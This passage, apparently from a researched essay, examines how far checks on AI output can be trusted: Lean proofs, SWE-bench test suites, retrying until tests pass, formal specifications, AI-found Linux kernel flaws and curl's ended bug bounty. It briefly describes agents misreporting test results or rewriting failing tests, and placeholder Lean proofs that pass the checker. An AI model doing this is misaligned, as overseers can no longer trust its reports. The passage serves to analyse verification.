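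Many leading mathematicians nevertheless regard understanding as the purpose of their work. Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* two months before the Riemann proof. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost had to find new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will break this link between solving problems and understanding. They do not suggest that a checked theorem might be false.

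A day later De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, made the same point by distinguishing two notions of proof. A machine can check a *logical* proof, and an *intelligible* proof gives people ideas that they can use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous one without grasping why it worked. De Toffoli and Duede accept that the Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations secures certainty, but they call the result an answer and not yet a solution. Duede and Davey have argued that a checker can give *a priori* knowledge. That is compatible with *After Math*, because their argument is about whether we know that a theorem is true, while *After Math* is about what else we want from a proof.

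Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding also has practical value, because people who lack it often cannot work out which question they need answered. A service that only returned correct answers would therefore help them less than they expect. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that standards of understanding and proof have changed before and thinks a "village of mathematicians" may be able to interpret what a machine produces. Explanations of the Jacobian counterexample arrived within weeks, which supports his view, but that map fits on three lines, and longer results may be harder to explain.

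### Relying on checks that other people ran

Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis have never run a proof checker. Duede and Davey's argument doesn't cover them, because they have only a report that the proof passed. Burge addressed this situation too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, his work on computer proofs grew out of his earlier work on relying on what other people tell us, which he also held we have a basic warrant to do. But grounds for doubt can override that warrant, and anyone who follows the news about AI and mathematics has seen announcements that failed. A sensible reader will want to know who ran which checker on what. Because those are facts about events, the reader's knowledge of the theorem is empirical, like most people's knowledge that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it can still be very secure.

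Additional reports that a proof passed a checker make belief in the theorem more secure only up to a point, because a bug in the checker's kernel would mislead everyone who ran it. Once a few credible people have repeated the check, a reader learns more from a run on a different checker than from another person's run on the same one.

Readers also treat the absence of reported errors as evidence that a proof is correct. Tanswell and Berg mention the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's idea that we can be justified in believing something partly because, if it were wrong, we would have heard by now. This applies only if capable people are looking for errors and would report them. The Riemann hypothesis meets this condition well, since anyone with a good desktop computer can rebuild the compact proof in an afternoon and would become famous for finding a flaw. The absence of reported errors gives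 little support to the more obscure of OpenAI's 722 papers, whose formal statements may have had no outside readers.

Finally, a reader has to find out exactly what the checker verified. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park 2026) describes two attempts to formalise the disproof in Lean. One failed because the system filled gaps in Lean's libraries with placeholders that passed the type checker but proved nothing. The other succeeded, but it assumed two deep results from number theory without proving them in Lean, and listed them as hypotheses in the statement of the theorem. Someone who hears only that the disproof "has been formalised" could easily miss these assumptions. Lean checked that the disproof follows from the two results, but belief in the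 results themselves still rests on proofs that mathematicians wrote and refereed over the past century.

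## Software patches that pass their tests

A Lean proof covers every case. Most software comes with a weaker check, a *test suite*, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what its developers expect. Tests take little effort and catch many mistakes, but they cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers can receive about 18 quintillion different pairs, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. A program that passes its tests may therefore still be wrong on any input they don't include.

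### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

Researchers have measured how much this matters on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, which is a user's bug report or request for a change. An AI agent gets the issue and the code from before the project's developers resolved it, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass tests from the developers' own solution, the *reference patch*, which the agent never sees. At least one of these tests fails on the original code, and the patch must make every such test pass without breaking the others.

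Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 software developers. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-PROOF* that a typical task in the set has one test for the fix and 50 that check whether existing behaviour still works.

The benchmark's own software runs the tests after the agent has finished. This matters because an agent's statement that all tests passed is itself unchecked output. The agent may have run only some of the tests, rewritten one that failed, or run none. Anyone who wants to rely on a pass has to run the original tests on the finished code, or leave that to a program the agent cannot alter.

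*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrong patch that passed the test for a task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Seaborn's PolyFit function fits a curve to a set of points, and the task was to make it handle missing data. The sensible solution is to drop any point that lacks a coordinate. IBM's agent instead removed missing values from the *x* and *y* lists separately, and made the function stop with an error if the lists then had different lengths. In the benchmark's test, every point with a missing coordinate lacked both, so the lists stayed the same length and the patch passed.

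Suppose the points are (1, 2), (2, missing) and (3, 6). The patched function finds three *x* values and two *y* values and stops, although two complete points remain. The failure is worse if one point lacks its *x* and another lacks its *y*, because the lists then have equal lengths and the function fits a curve to wrongly paired numbers without warning.

### How many passing patches are wrong

UTBoost, the system that exposed this patch, has GPT-4o write extra tests and runs them on both the agent's patch and the reference patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks and in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection. Among the patches that had passed those inadequate tests, 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong on Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) on Lite. Both percentages cover only tasks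 with tests known to be weak, so neither is an error rate for a whole benchmark.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in how SWE-bench read test results, separate from the problem of weak tests. SWE-bench identified which tests had passed by searching a text log, and it misparsed entries that ran over more than one line. As a result, it had counted 79 wrong patches in Verified as passing.

The benchmark also leaves a gap by running only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the projects' other tests too, on patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then used a language model to look for tests on which a passing patch and the reference patch behaved differently, and it found one for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference need not be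 a mistake, because issues often leave details open. The researchers examined 77 of these differing patches and judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong. Overall, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the existing tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that could pass, and more tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, 25 patches did not convert a database password to text before handing it on. The original test missed this error because it used only a password that was already text.

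Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. For 53 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the reference patch, and the researchers had to correct those tests by hand. Without those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total.

These results give a rough estimate of the false-accept rate for the top-ranked agent. It passed the original tests on 394 of the 500 tasks and the strengthened tests on 311. If the strengthened tests are right and the original tests never rejected a correct patch, the agent failed to solve 189 tasks and the original tests missed 83 of those failures, a false-accept rate of 44%. Someone who knew only the agent's record would be 62% confident in one of its patches, and learning that the patch had passed the original tests would raise this to 79%, so most of the confidence comes from the quality of the generator.

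In September 2026 Ma and colleagues tested a stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the original tests on 85.0% of the 500 Verified tasks. For each passing patch, a language model tried to write a new test that the reference patch would pass and the agent's patch would fail. This audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%, and lowered the agent's pass rate to 58.2%. The drop of 26.8 percentage points is a share of all 500 tasks, though the paper presents it as a share of the passing patches.

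That is close to the 29.6% that Wang, Pradel and Liu found with older agents, but both figures include patches that differ harmlessly from the reference patch. If the share of differing patches that are certainly wrong were the same as in their sample, they would make up about 9% of Opus 4.8's passing patches. A tenth is therefore a cautious estimate of the share of passing patches that are wrong, while counting every difference as an error gives a third.

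### Tests that reject right patches

Another Django task concerns a date field that crashed when a visitor entered an enormous year. According to the issue, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the test requires one function to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns whatever the visitor typed, as Django already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) give this example in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a study of tests that are too strict.

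Overly strict tests are harder to identify than weak ones. One wrong patch that passes proves that a test is weak, but a failing patch doesn't prove that a test is too strict, because the patch may be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each issue and its tests, and flagged a task only if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. They first tried this method on tasks that had already been classified using human reviews and agents' results. It flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They then applied it to the 500 Verified tasks, and it flagged 117 (23%). The top 30 entries on the public leaderboard solve 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

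Flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran an experiment. They had Claude loosen only the test requirements that the issue did not support, then retested 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. They also reran the original tests to check the failures that leaderboard entrants had reported, and did not count a patch if its failure did not recur.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When the researchers made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed, and most of those they inspected missed a case related to the issue. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on how many of the rejected patches were right. However, OpenAI's own audit also found tests that reject correct solutions, in at least 59.4% of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently.

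False accepts and false rejects partly cancel in an agent's overall score, but they do not cancel for someone deciding whether to use a particular patch. When a check rejects only a few correct answers, the main harm is wasted time, but some of these tests reject nearly all of them. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch in 30% of attempts and a wrong patch that passes the tests in another 2%. If the tests accept every correct patch, 94% of the passing patches are correct. If they reject nine in ten correct patches over an arbitrary detail, the figure drops to 60%, and the agent needs more attempts before anything passes.

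### Trying again until something passes

Attempts take little effort, so people often let an agent keep trying until the tests pass. This makes the accepted patches less trustworthy, even when the agent learns nothing from its failures and later attempts are no worse than earlier ones.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. On an easy task, each attempt has a 0.5 chance of producing a right patch that passes and a 0.01 chance of producing a wrong patch that passes. On a hard task, these chances are 0.001 and 0.02. In the first round, about 250 right patches and 5 wrong ones pass on the easy tasks, and about 10 wrong patches and hardly any right ones pass on the hard tasks. About 94% of the patches that pass are right.

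After a few rounds, nearly all the easy tasks have an accepted patch, so most of the remaining attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted patch is 20 times as likely to be wrong as right. The table shows the results if the agent stops working on a task once a patch passes or once it reaches a limit.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are right |
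|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 15 | 94% |
| 5 | 479 | 57 | 89% |
| 10 | 494 | 101 | 83% |
| 50 | 506 | 321 | 61% |
| No limit | 514 | 486 | 51% |

Removing the five-attempt limit adds 35 correct patches and 429 incorrect ones. If an incorrect patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, five attempts is the best limit in this example.

For a single task, let *r* be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *w* the chance that it is wrong and passes. The chance of having accepted a right patch after up to *N* attempts is

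*r*/(*r* + *w*) × (1 − (1 − *r* − *w*)ᴺ).

The second factor, the chance that at least one patch has passed, approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor, the share of accepted patches that are right, does not depend on *N*. It is 98% for the easy tasks and 5% for the hard ones.

A user usually cannot tell in advance which tasks are hard, but the number of attempts is a good clue. In the example, a patch that passes on the first attempt is correct 94% of the time, compared with 61% for one that first passes on the fifth attempt and 9% for one that first passes on the tenth. A report that the tests passed is therefore much less informative if it leaves out how many attempts failed.

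Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in real answers to mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts small models needed before an automatic check accepted an answer, and had human experts grade a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that also graded the answers rejected only 24% and 13% of those in the last group, so each missed at least half of the errors there.

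Early research on repeated attempts was more encouraging. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) generated up to 10,000 answers per problem, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing with more attempts, though the paper also reported that software tests accept some incorrect programs and reject some correct ones. Iyengar uses the same data to illustrate that having a correct answer among many attempts is not enough. Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of the sampled MATH problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

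Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (November 2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* how much an imperfect check limits the gain from repeated attempts. They accepted programs using the short test suites of HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, then used much longer versions of those suites to check whether the accepted programs were right. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was great enough, making no attempts was best. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, and Stroebl and his colleagues could not explain the difference.

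They also found that programs from weaker models are more often wrong after passing. This is compatible with Iyengar's measurements on HumanEval, where the tests passed only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes fewer of them. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then with those false-accept rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be right, and 97% of the strong model's.

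More recent work tries to set the limits by measurement. Iyengar's method, published in October 2026, uses a small sample of tasks with known answers to estimate which model to use, how many attempts to allow and how strict to make the check. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, a language model scored each patch. With a single attempt per task, discarding low-scoring patches reduced the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this also discarded some correct patches, with no other attempts to replace them. A strict filter helped only with four or more attempts. But Iyengar counts a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, so anyone for whom a wrong patch is worse than none should stop sooner than the method recommends.

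Improving the check is often a better use of effort than generating more attempts. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs on which candidate programs give different results. The agent doesn't have to know the right result, because if a problem has a single right answer and two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong. One such input exposed a wrong program that had passed the test suite of a competitive-programming benchmark.

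### Formal specifications for code

A proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out, but it needs a formal specification, an exact statement of what the code should do. Ma and colleagues prepared specifications for all 500 Verified tasks. In one task, Matplotlib, a plotting library, cut off parts of some charts because it calculated the edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie within the edges and each of the four edges to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a frame much larger than the chart would satisfy the specification.

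Language models that could see the reference patch and the hidden tests wrote the specifications. Programs then confirmed that the reference patch satisfied each specification and that the original faulty code did not. Other models tried to find incorrect code that satisfied a specification or correct code that violated it. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests with different kinds of help. The ranges cover three systems for writing and checking the proofs.

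| What the agent had | Tasks on which its patch passed |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct formal specification raised the score by about ten points, of which about three can come from revealing where the fix belongs. It also made passing the tests a more reliable sign that a patch was correct. Requiring a proof as well, and a match between the proved code and the submitted patch, lowered the score by only 0.9 points on average. When the agent had a carefully structured English specification instead, it passed the tests on 97.8% of tasks, but the search for differences from the reference patch reduced this to 80.0%. Part of that contrast may come from the checks, since a formal specification can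 allow a harmless difference that the search would count.

Agents gained nothing from writing their own specifications. Only 56% of the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote from the issue alone passed an audit by other models. About 42% covered too little of what the issue asked for, which was by far the most common fault. If a fix belongs in three functions and the specification describes only two, the agent can write a valid proof that those two are correct and still leave the bug in place, because the proof doesn't cover the third.

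Even with a good specification, the proof covers only a version of the fix written in the verifier's language, not the Python code that people run, and it assumes certain facts about the functions that the fix calls. To check that their reference versions matched the real code, Ma and colleagues compared the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs per task and had language models look for discrepancies. They acknowledge that this is evidence, not proof. Some tasks do not suit the approach. Of the 266 harder tasks they tried from SWE-bench Pro, 22 had no usable specification, mostly because the developers had only renamed or moved code.

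### Comparison with a program that already works

For some jobs, a working program can serve as the specification. Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games compile their code with the same compiler the studio used and compare the result with the original game byte for byte. If every byte matches, the two programs behave identically on every input, whether a person or a language model wrote the code. This check is almost complete, but it does not cover variable names and comments, which the compiler discards.

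Developers who translate a program into another language cannot expect identical bytes, so they have to compare behaviour. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. Sumner also set off the search that produced the two-thirds bound on the zeta zeros. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that Bun's team works at Anthropic. The translation covered 535,496 lines, took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

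Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so, as Willison (2026) points out, they could also be used to check the new version. According to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, the Rust version passed the whole suite on six platforms before Sumner adopted it, and nobody had removed or skipped a test. Yet 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but not in the new one) later came to light. The developers say they have fixed them all. The old version could have supplied the expected result for any input, but the suite compared the two versions only on the inputs it contained.

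The old version had bugs, and the team counts 128 that the new one fixes, so an exact match was not quite the aim either. A byte-for-byte comparison would have required keeping those bugs. With a looser comparison, someone has to decide which program is right each time the two differ.

Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, doubted that the work should be called complete. By 27 July the team had gone 11 weeks without a stable release, and the number of open code changes from its automated account had nearly doubled in 18 days, to 2,475. Lockwood's warning about the effort needed to finish such a project is reasonable, although the number of proposed changes doesn't measure how many errors the translation contains.

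Bun 1.4, the first stable version written in Rust, came out on 20 August. Its release notes (Bun, 2026) include results on tests that other people wrote for Node.js, the established program that Bun aims to replace. Bun passed 349 of 358 tests for handling files and 191 of 224 for encrypted connections, but only 22 of 110 for the debugging interface.

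## Security flaws reported by AI, and who pays for checking them

Attackers look for the unusual inputs that a test suite leaves out, and language models are now good at finding them too. But when a model reports a flaw, someone still has to check whether it is real and whether anyone could use it to do harm.

### A check that can only confirm

The most convincing evidence for a reported flaw is a *demonstration*, a small program or input that triggers the flaw. Suppose a report claims that an ordinary user can gain an administrator's rights. The recipient sets up an isolated machine, logs in as an ordinary user, runs the demonstration and checks whether that user now has an administrator's rights. If so, the flaw is real, whether or not the sender understood it. The demonstration is a certificate, like the three points that refute the Jacobian conjecture.

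The test machine has to resemble the ones people use. A demonstration that works only after someone has switched off the usual protections confirms a different and less alarming claim. The recipient of a report should decide what counts as success, not the sender, because some behaviour that looks dangerous is what the developers intended.

If the demonstration fails, or the sender doesn't supply one, the flaw may still exist. The sender may have lacked the time or skill, or the recipient's machine may have a slightly different version of the software. A demonstration shows that one sequence of inputs does harm, but a program is safe only if no sequence does, and nobody can try them all. A demonstration is therefore a one-sided check that can confirm a claim but not refute it, the reverse of Popper's experiments.

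A failed attempt is still weak evidence against the report if the attempt was serious. Let *p* be the chance that the report is right and *d* the chance that a tester manages to demonstrate a flaw that is really there. If a flaw that doesn't exist never yields a working demonstration, the chance that the report is right after a failed attempt is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8, a failed test lowers the chance that the flaw is real from 50% to 17%. The chance falls to zero only if the tester never misses a real flaw. If nobody has tested for the flaw, *d* is zero and the chance stays at 50%.

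Showing that software has no flaws of a given kind requires a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude formally proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and controls what each program and user may do. It is unrelated to the kernels of proof checkers. In October 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model search the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the stages of the work, and *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives most of the numbers.

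1. Scout agents picked out the parts of the code most worth examining.
2. Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic. The run produced 2,308 possible flaws.
3. Triage agents tried to reproduce each one on an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724.
4. Further agents tried to turn these into demonstrations that gave an ordinary user full control. The machines ran a standard version of Linux with its protections on. The agents produced 1,169 working demonstrations. After comparing variants and the fixes they needed, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.
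5. Agents drafted patches for people to review.

The agents failed to reproduce 584 of the possible flaws, but some of these may be real and the agents just couldn't trigger them. A reproduced flaw can be serious even if it doesn't give a user full control, and the agents built 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of finding the flaws at $1.2 million, based on the company's public prices for using the model. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, calculates this as roughly $1,280 per flaw. A July run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. All these figures exclude the pay of the people who built the system and reviewed its results.

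OpenAI's researchers had to review the reports and patches before forwarding them to the kernel's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into it. After ten days of running and analysis, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the flaws. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. Some of this progress came from Linux developers working independently. Leong's statement that OpenAI had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws was premature, since at least 545 had not reached public discussion.

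The maintainers cannot accept a patch just because it stops the demonstration from working. There may be another way to reach the same fault, and the patch may break something else. Kernel patches are a different kind of task from those in SWE-bench, but if a tenth of the 948 patches were also wrong, someone who knows the code would have to find about 95 bad ones.

### Logic bugs

OpenAI's agents could tell when they had succeeded, because a computer can report which rights a user has. A program can also easily detect crashes and damaged memory. *Logic bugs* are harder to notice because the program keeps running while breaking a rule that its developers may never have written down. If a banking program takes money out of one account without adding it to the other, it doesn't crash. To notice the error, someone has to know that a transfer should leave the total unchanged. Programmers call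 such a rule an *invariant*.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. In software testing, an "oracle" is anything that distinguishes right behaviour from wrong. The researchers used 21 bugs that developers had already fixed. Nine were in the database program SQLite, eight in an image library, and four in two programs that compress data.

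In *agentic code review*, the model reads the code, looks for places where a rule might fail, and tests them. With *informal correctness proofs*, it tries to prove in ordinary language that the code obeys the rule, and a gap in the proof points to a possible bug. *Fuzzing* runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, and here the model wrote the checks that decide whether a result is wrong. In *symbolic execution*, an engine runs the code with symbols instead of particular values, then works out which values would break the rule.

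*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how many of 21 bugs the model Claude Mythos 5 found, with each method run three times per bug.

| Method | Given only the code | Also told which rule the code breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

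Knowing the rule made a large difference with every method except fuzzing. With a good specification, the model could find nearly all the bugs, but when it had to work out the specification itself, it missed almost half of them even with the best method. The symbolic execution result is also an example of a one-sided check. The model found the 13 bugs while reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two. All 13 were real, so treating the engine's failure to confirm a bug as a refutation would have meant discarding 11 real bugs.

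To confirm a find, the researchers ran the model's input on both the faulty version and the developers' repaired version. If the results differed, the input had triggered the bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in a run, but scoring took place afterward, so the model couldn't learn from it. The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the rule. Some successes may have been lucky, though the poor results of fuzzing suggest that these bugs are seldom found by luck alone.

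The bugs are also old enough that the models' training data may have described them. In code review without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, but part of that improvement could come from memorization. The researchers tested for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Antipov's Russian news report *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026) notes that newer models do recall some of them.

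A new bug has no repaired version to compare with, so it is up to the developers to confirm it. The models found 316 other bugs in old versions of the same programs. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, which is good evidence that those 189 were real. Anthropic is passing on the remaining 127.

The researchers also found a flaw in macOS that could give any local user full control, and Apple has fixed it. They found dozens of faults in the compiler for the Rust language and more than 100 in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. The verifier is itself a checker, since it inspects small programs before the kernel runs them. One of its faults had existed since 2020 and made it accept programs that it should have rejected. Antipov says the kernel's developers have received all the reports about the verifier and have been issuing fixes for months.

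### The end of curl's bug bounty

Most people who send in a flaw found by AI have done much less checking than OpenAI or Anthropic. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the bounty had led to about 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000, which is at least about $1,150 per flaw. That was good value, because many other programs depend on curl.

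Then people began sending reports that a language model had written and nobody had checked. Stenberg published a collection of them. According to *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop*, they describe alarming flaws and include what look like clear demonstrations, but none turned out to be a real vulnerability when a knowledgeable developer examined it. Someone has to run such a demonstration before it can confirm a flaw. A model had written each report in seconds, and a person needed far longer to work out that it was wrong.

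LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, lists several remedies Stenberg tried. He added a question to the submission form about whether the sender had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports a total of 20 for the year by the time Stenberg announced the end of the bounty.

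Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blames rewards for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". It still welcomes valid reports but no longer pays for them, and it won't help anyone collect a reward from another source. It also threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time.

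Stenberg blames the senders, who label every report critical in the hope of a large reward, rather than AI itself. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects coverage of the decision, notes that he knows of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. Even if curl could have enforced a ban on AI, it would have lost those reports.

### When a check is worth its cost

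Suppose a maintainer receives a report that is right with probability *p* and can check it perfectly at a cost of *c*. Acting on a right report gains *B*, mostly in harm avoided. Acting on a wrong one loses *L*, because the maintainer spends time changing sound code and may introduce a new fault. The maintainer has three options.

| What the maintainer does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 0 |
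| Acts on it without checking | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Checks it, and acts only if it is right | *pB* − *c* |

Checking the report is worthwhile only if the cost of the check, *c*, is less than both *pB* and (1 − *p*)*L*. If *c* is less than *pB*, checking is better than ignoring the report. If *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, checking is better than acting without a check, because *pB* − *c* is then more than *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

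If one report in 20 is right (*p* = 0.05), *B* is $10,000 and *L* is $2,000, these amounts are $500 and $1,900, so the maintainer should spend at most $500 on a check. A check that takes a developer three hours at $100 an hour would gain an average of $200 per report. Acting on every report unchecked would lose an average of $1,400 per report.

With the same *B* and *L*, a check is worth the most, about $1,670, when one report in six is right. Above that rate, the source is reliable enough that the main alternative to checking is acting without a check. If 95% of a sender's reports are right, a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than $100.

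If a one-sided check confirms only a share *d* of the right reports and the maintainer ignores the rest, the gain falls to *pdB* − *c*. With *d* = 0.6, the $500 limit falls to $300, and the developer's three hours are barely worth their cost.

This explains why maintainers ask senders for a demonstration. Checking several pages of claims about unfamiliar behaviour might cost $600 in developer time, which is over the limit, so the maintainer would do better to ignore the report. Running a demonstration on a spare machine might cost $50. Writing the demonstration is also less work for the sender, at least if the flaw is real, because the sender has already found it. Senders who can't produce one may not report at all, which raises *p* among the reports that arrive. But the maintainer may also miss real flaws that their finders couldn't demonstrate.

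*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how the security company zkSecurity used AI to scan OpenVM, a program that produces cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. Ordinary models reported several faults and confidently rated some of them critical. Their observations about the code were accurate, but nobody could have exploited the faults. The company's own AI system later returned many findings, including one with a detailed report and a minimal demonstration. zkSecurity needed only a very quick look to decide that this one was worth sending to OpenVM's developers, who confirmed and fixed it. The company didn't have time to examine all the other findings in depth, so they remain mostly unchecked.

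### How the cost moves to the recipient

When writing a convincing report took a skilled person a day, few people sent one that they didn't believe. This kept some wrong reports from reaching maintainers, but language models have removed the effort. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a year, of which five are right, and each costs $300 to check. With *B* at $10,000, the project gains $50,000 and spends $30,000. If another 150 reports arrive, all wrong, the project still gains $50,000 but spends $75,000. Only 2% of reports are now right, so the limit drops to $200, and a maintainer who follows the rule stops reading them. The five real flaws then go unrepaired, even though the people who found them reported them as carefully as before.

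People who send reports bear almost none of the cost of checking them. If a report costs $1 to generate and a correct one earns $1,000, sending it is profitable whenever its chance of being right is above one in 1,000. At that rate, a project that spends $300 checking each report would spend $300,000 for every real flaw. Ending the reward, as curl did, removes the motive, but it also stops paying people who find real flaws.

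Open-source maintainers are in a worse position than the rule suggests, because they pay *c* while most of *B* goes to users who don't pay them. A volunteer who considered only their own gain might decide that even a $50 check isn't worth making.

Senders can do more of the checking themselves. When Anthropic used an agent to find hundreds of possible bugs in popular Python libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, its researchers reviewed each one with a more laborious process than they would use on their own code, to avoid burdening the maintainers. OpenAI's demonstrations had a similar effect. Its run found 948 distinct flaws among 2,308 candidates (41%), and the whole process cost about $525 per candidate. If each flaw were worth the $10,000 in the example and *L* were still $2,000, checking would have been worthwhile at up to $1,180 per candidate.

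But even a correct report takes work to deal with, and demonstrating a flaw doesn't show that it matters. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month. Keles personally checked as many as possible instead of letting an agent send them all, but wondered whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were important. In terms of the rule, *p* was high but *B* may have been close to zero. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge *B* because the maintainers know much better how people use the software.

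The volume of real flaws has also grown. TechSpot (2026) reports that a typical release of the Linux kernel used to fix about 500 catalogued security flaws and now fixes nearly 2,000. The catalogue is broad, because the kernel's developers count almost any bug that can affect a running system as a possible vulnerability. Companies that distribute Linux then have to deliver the fixes. According to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, is moving to a new kernel release every two weeks to keep up. Where it can, it will offer users a temporary workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, while it prepares the patch.

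## Scientific hypotheses tested in the laboratory

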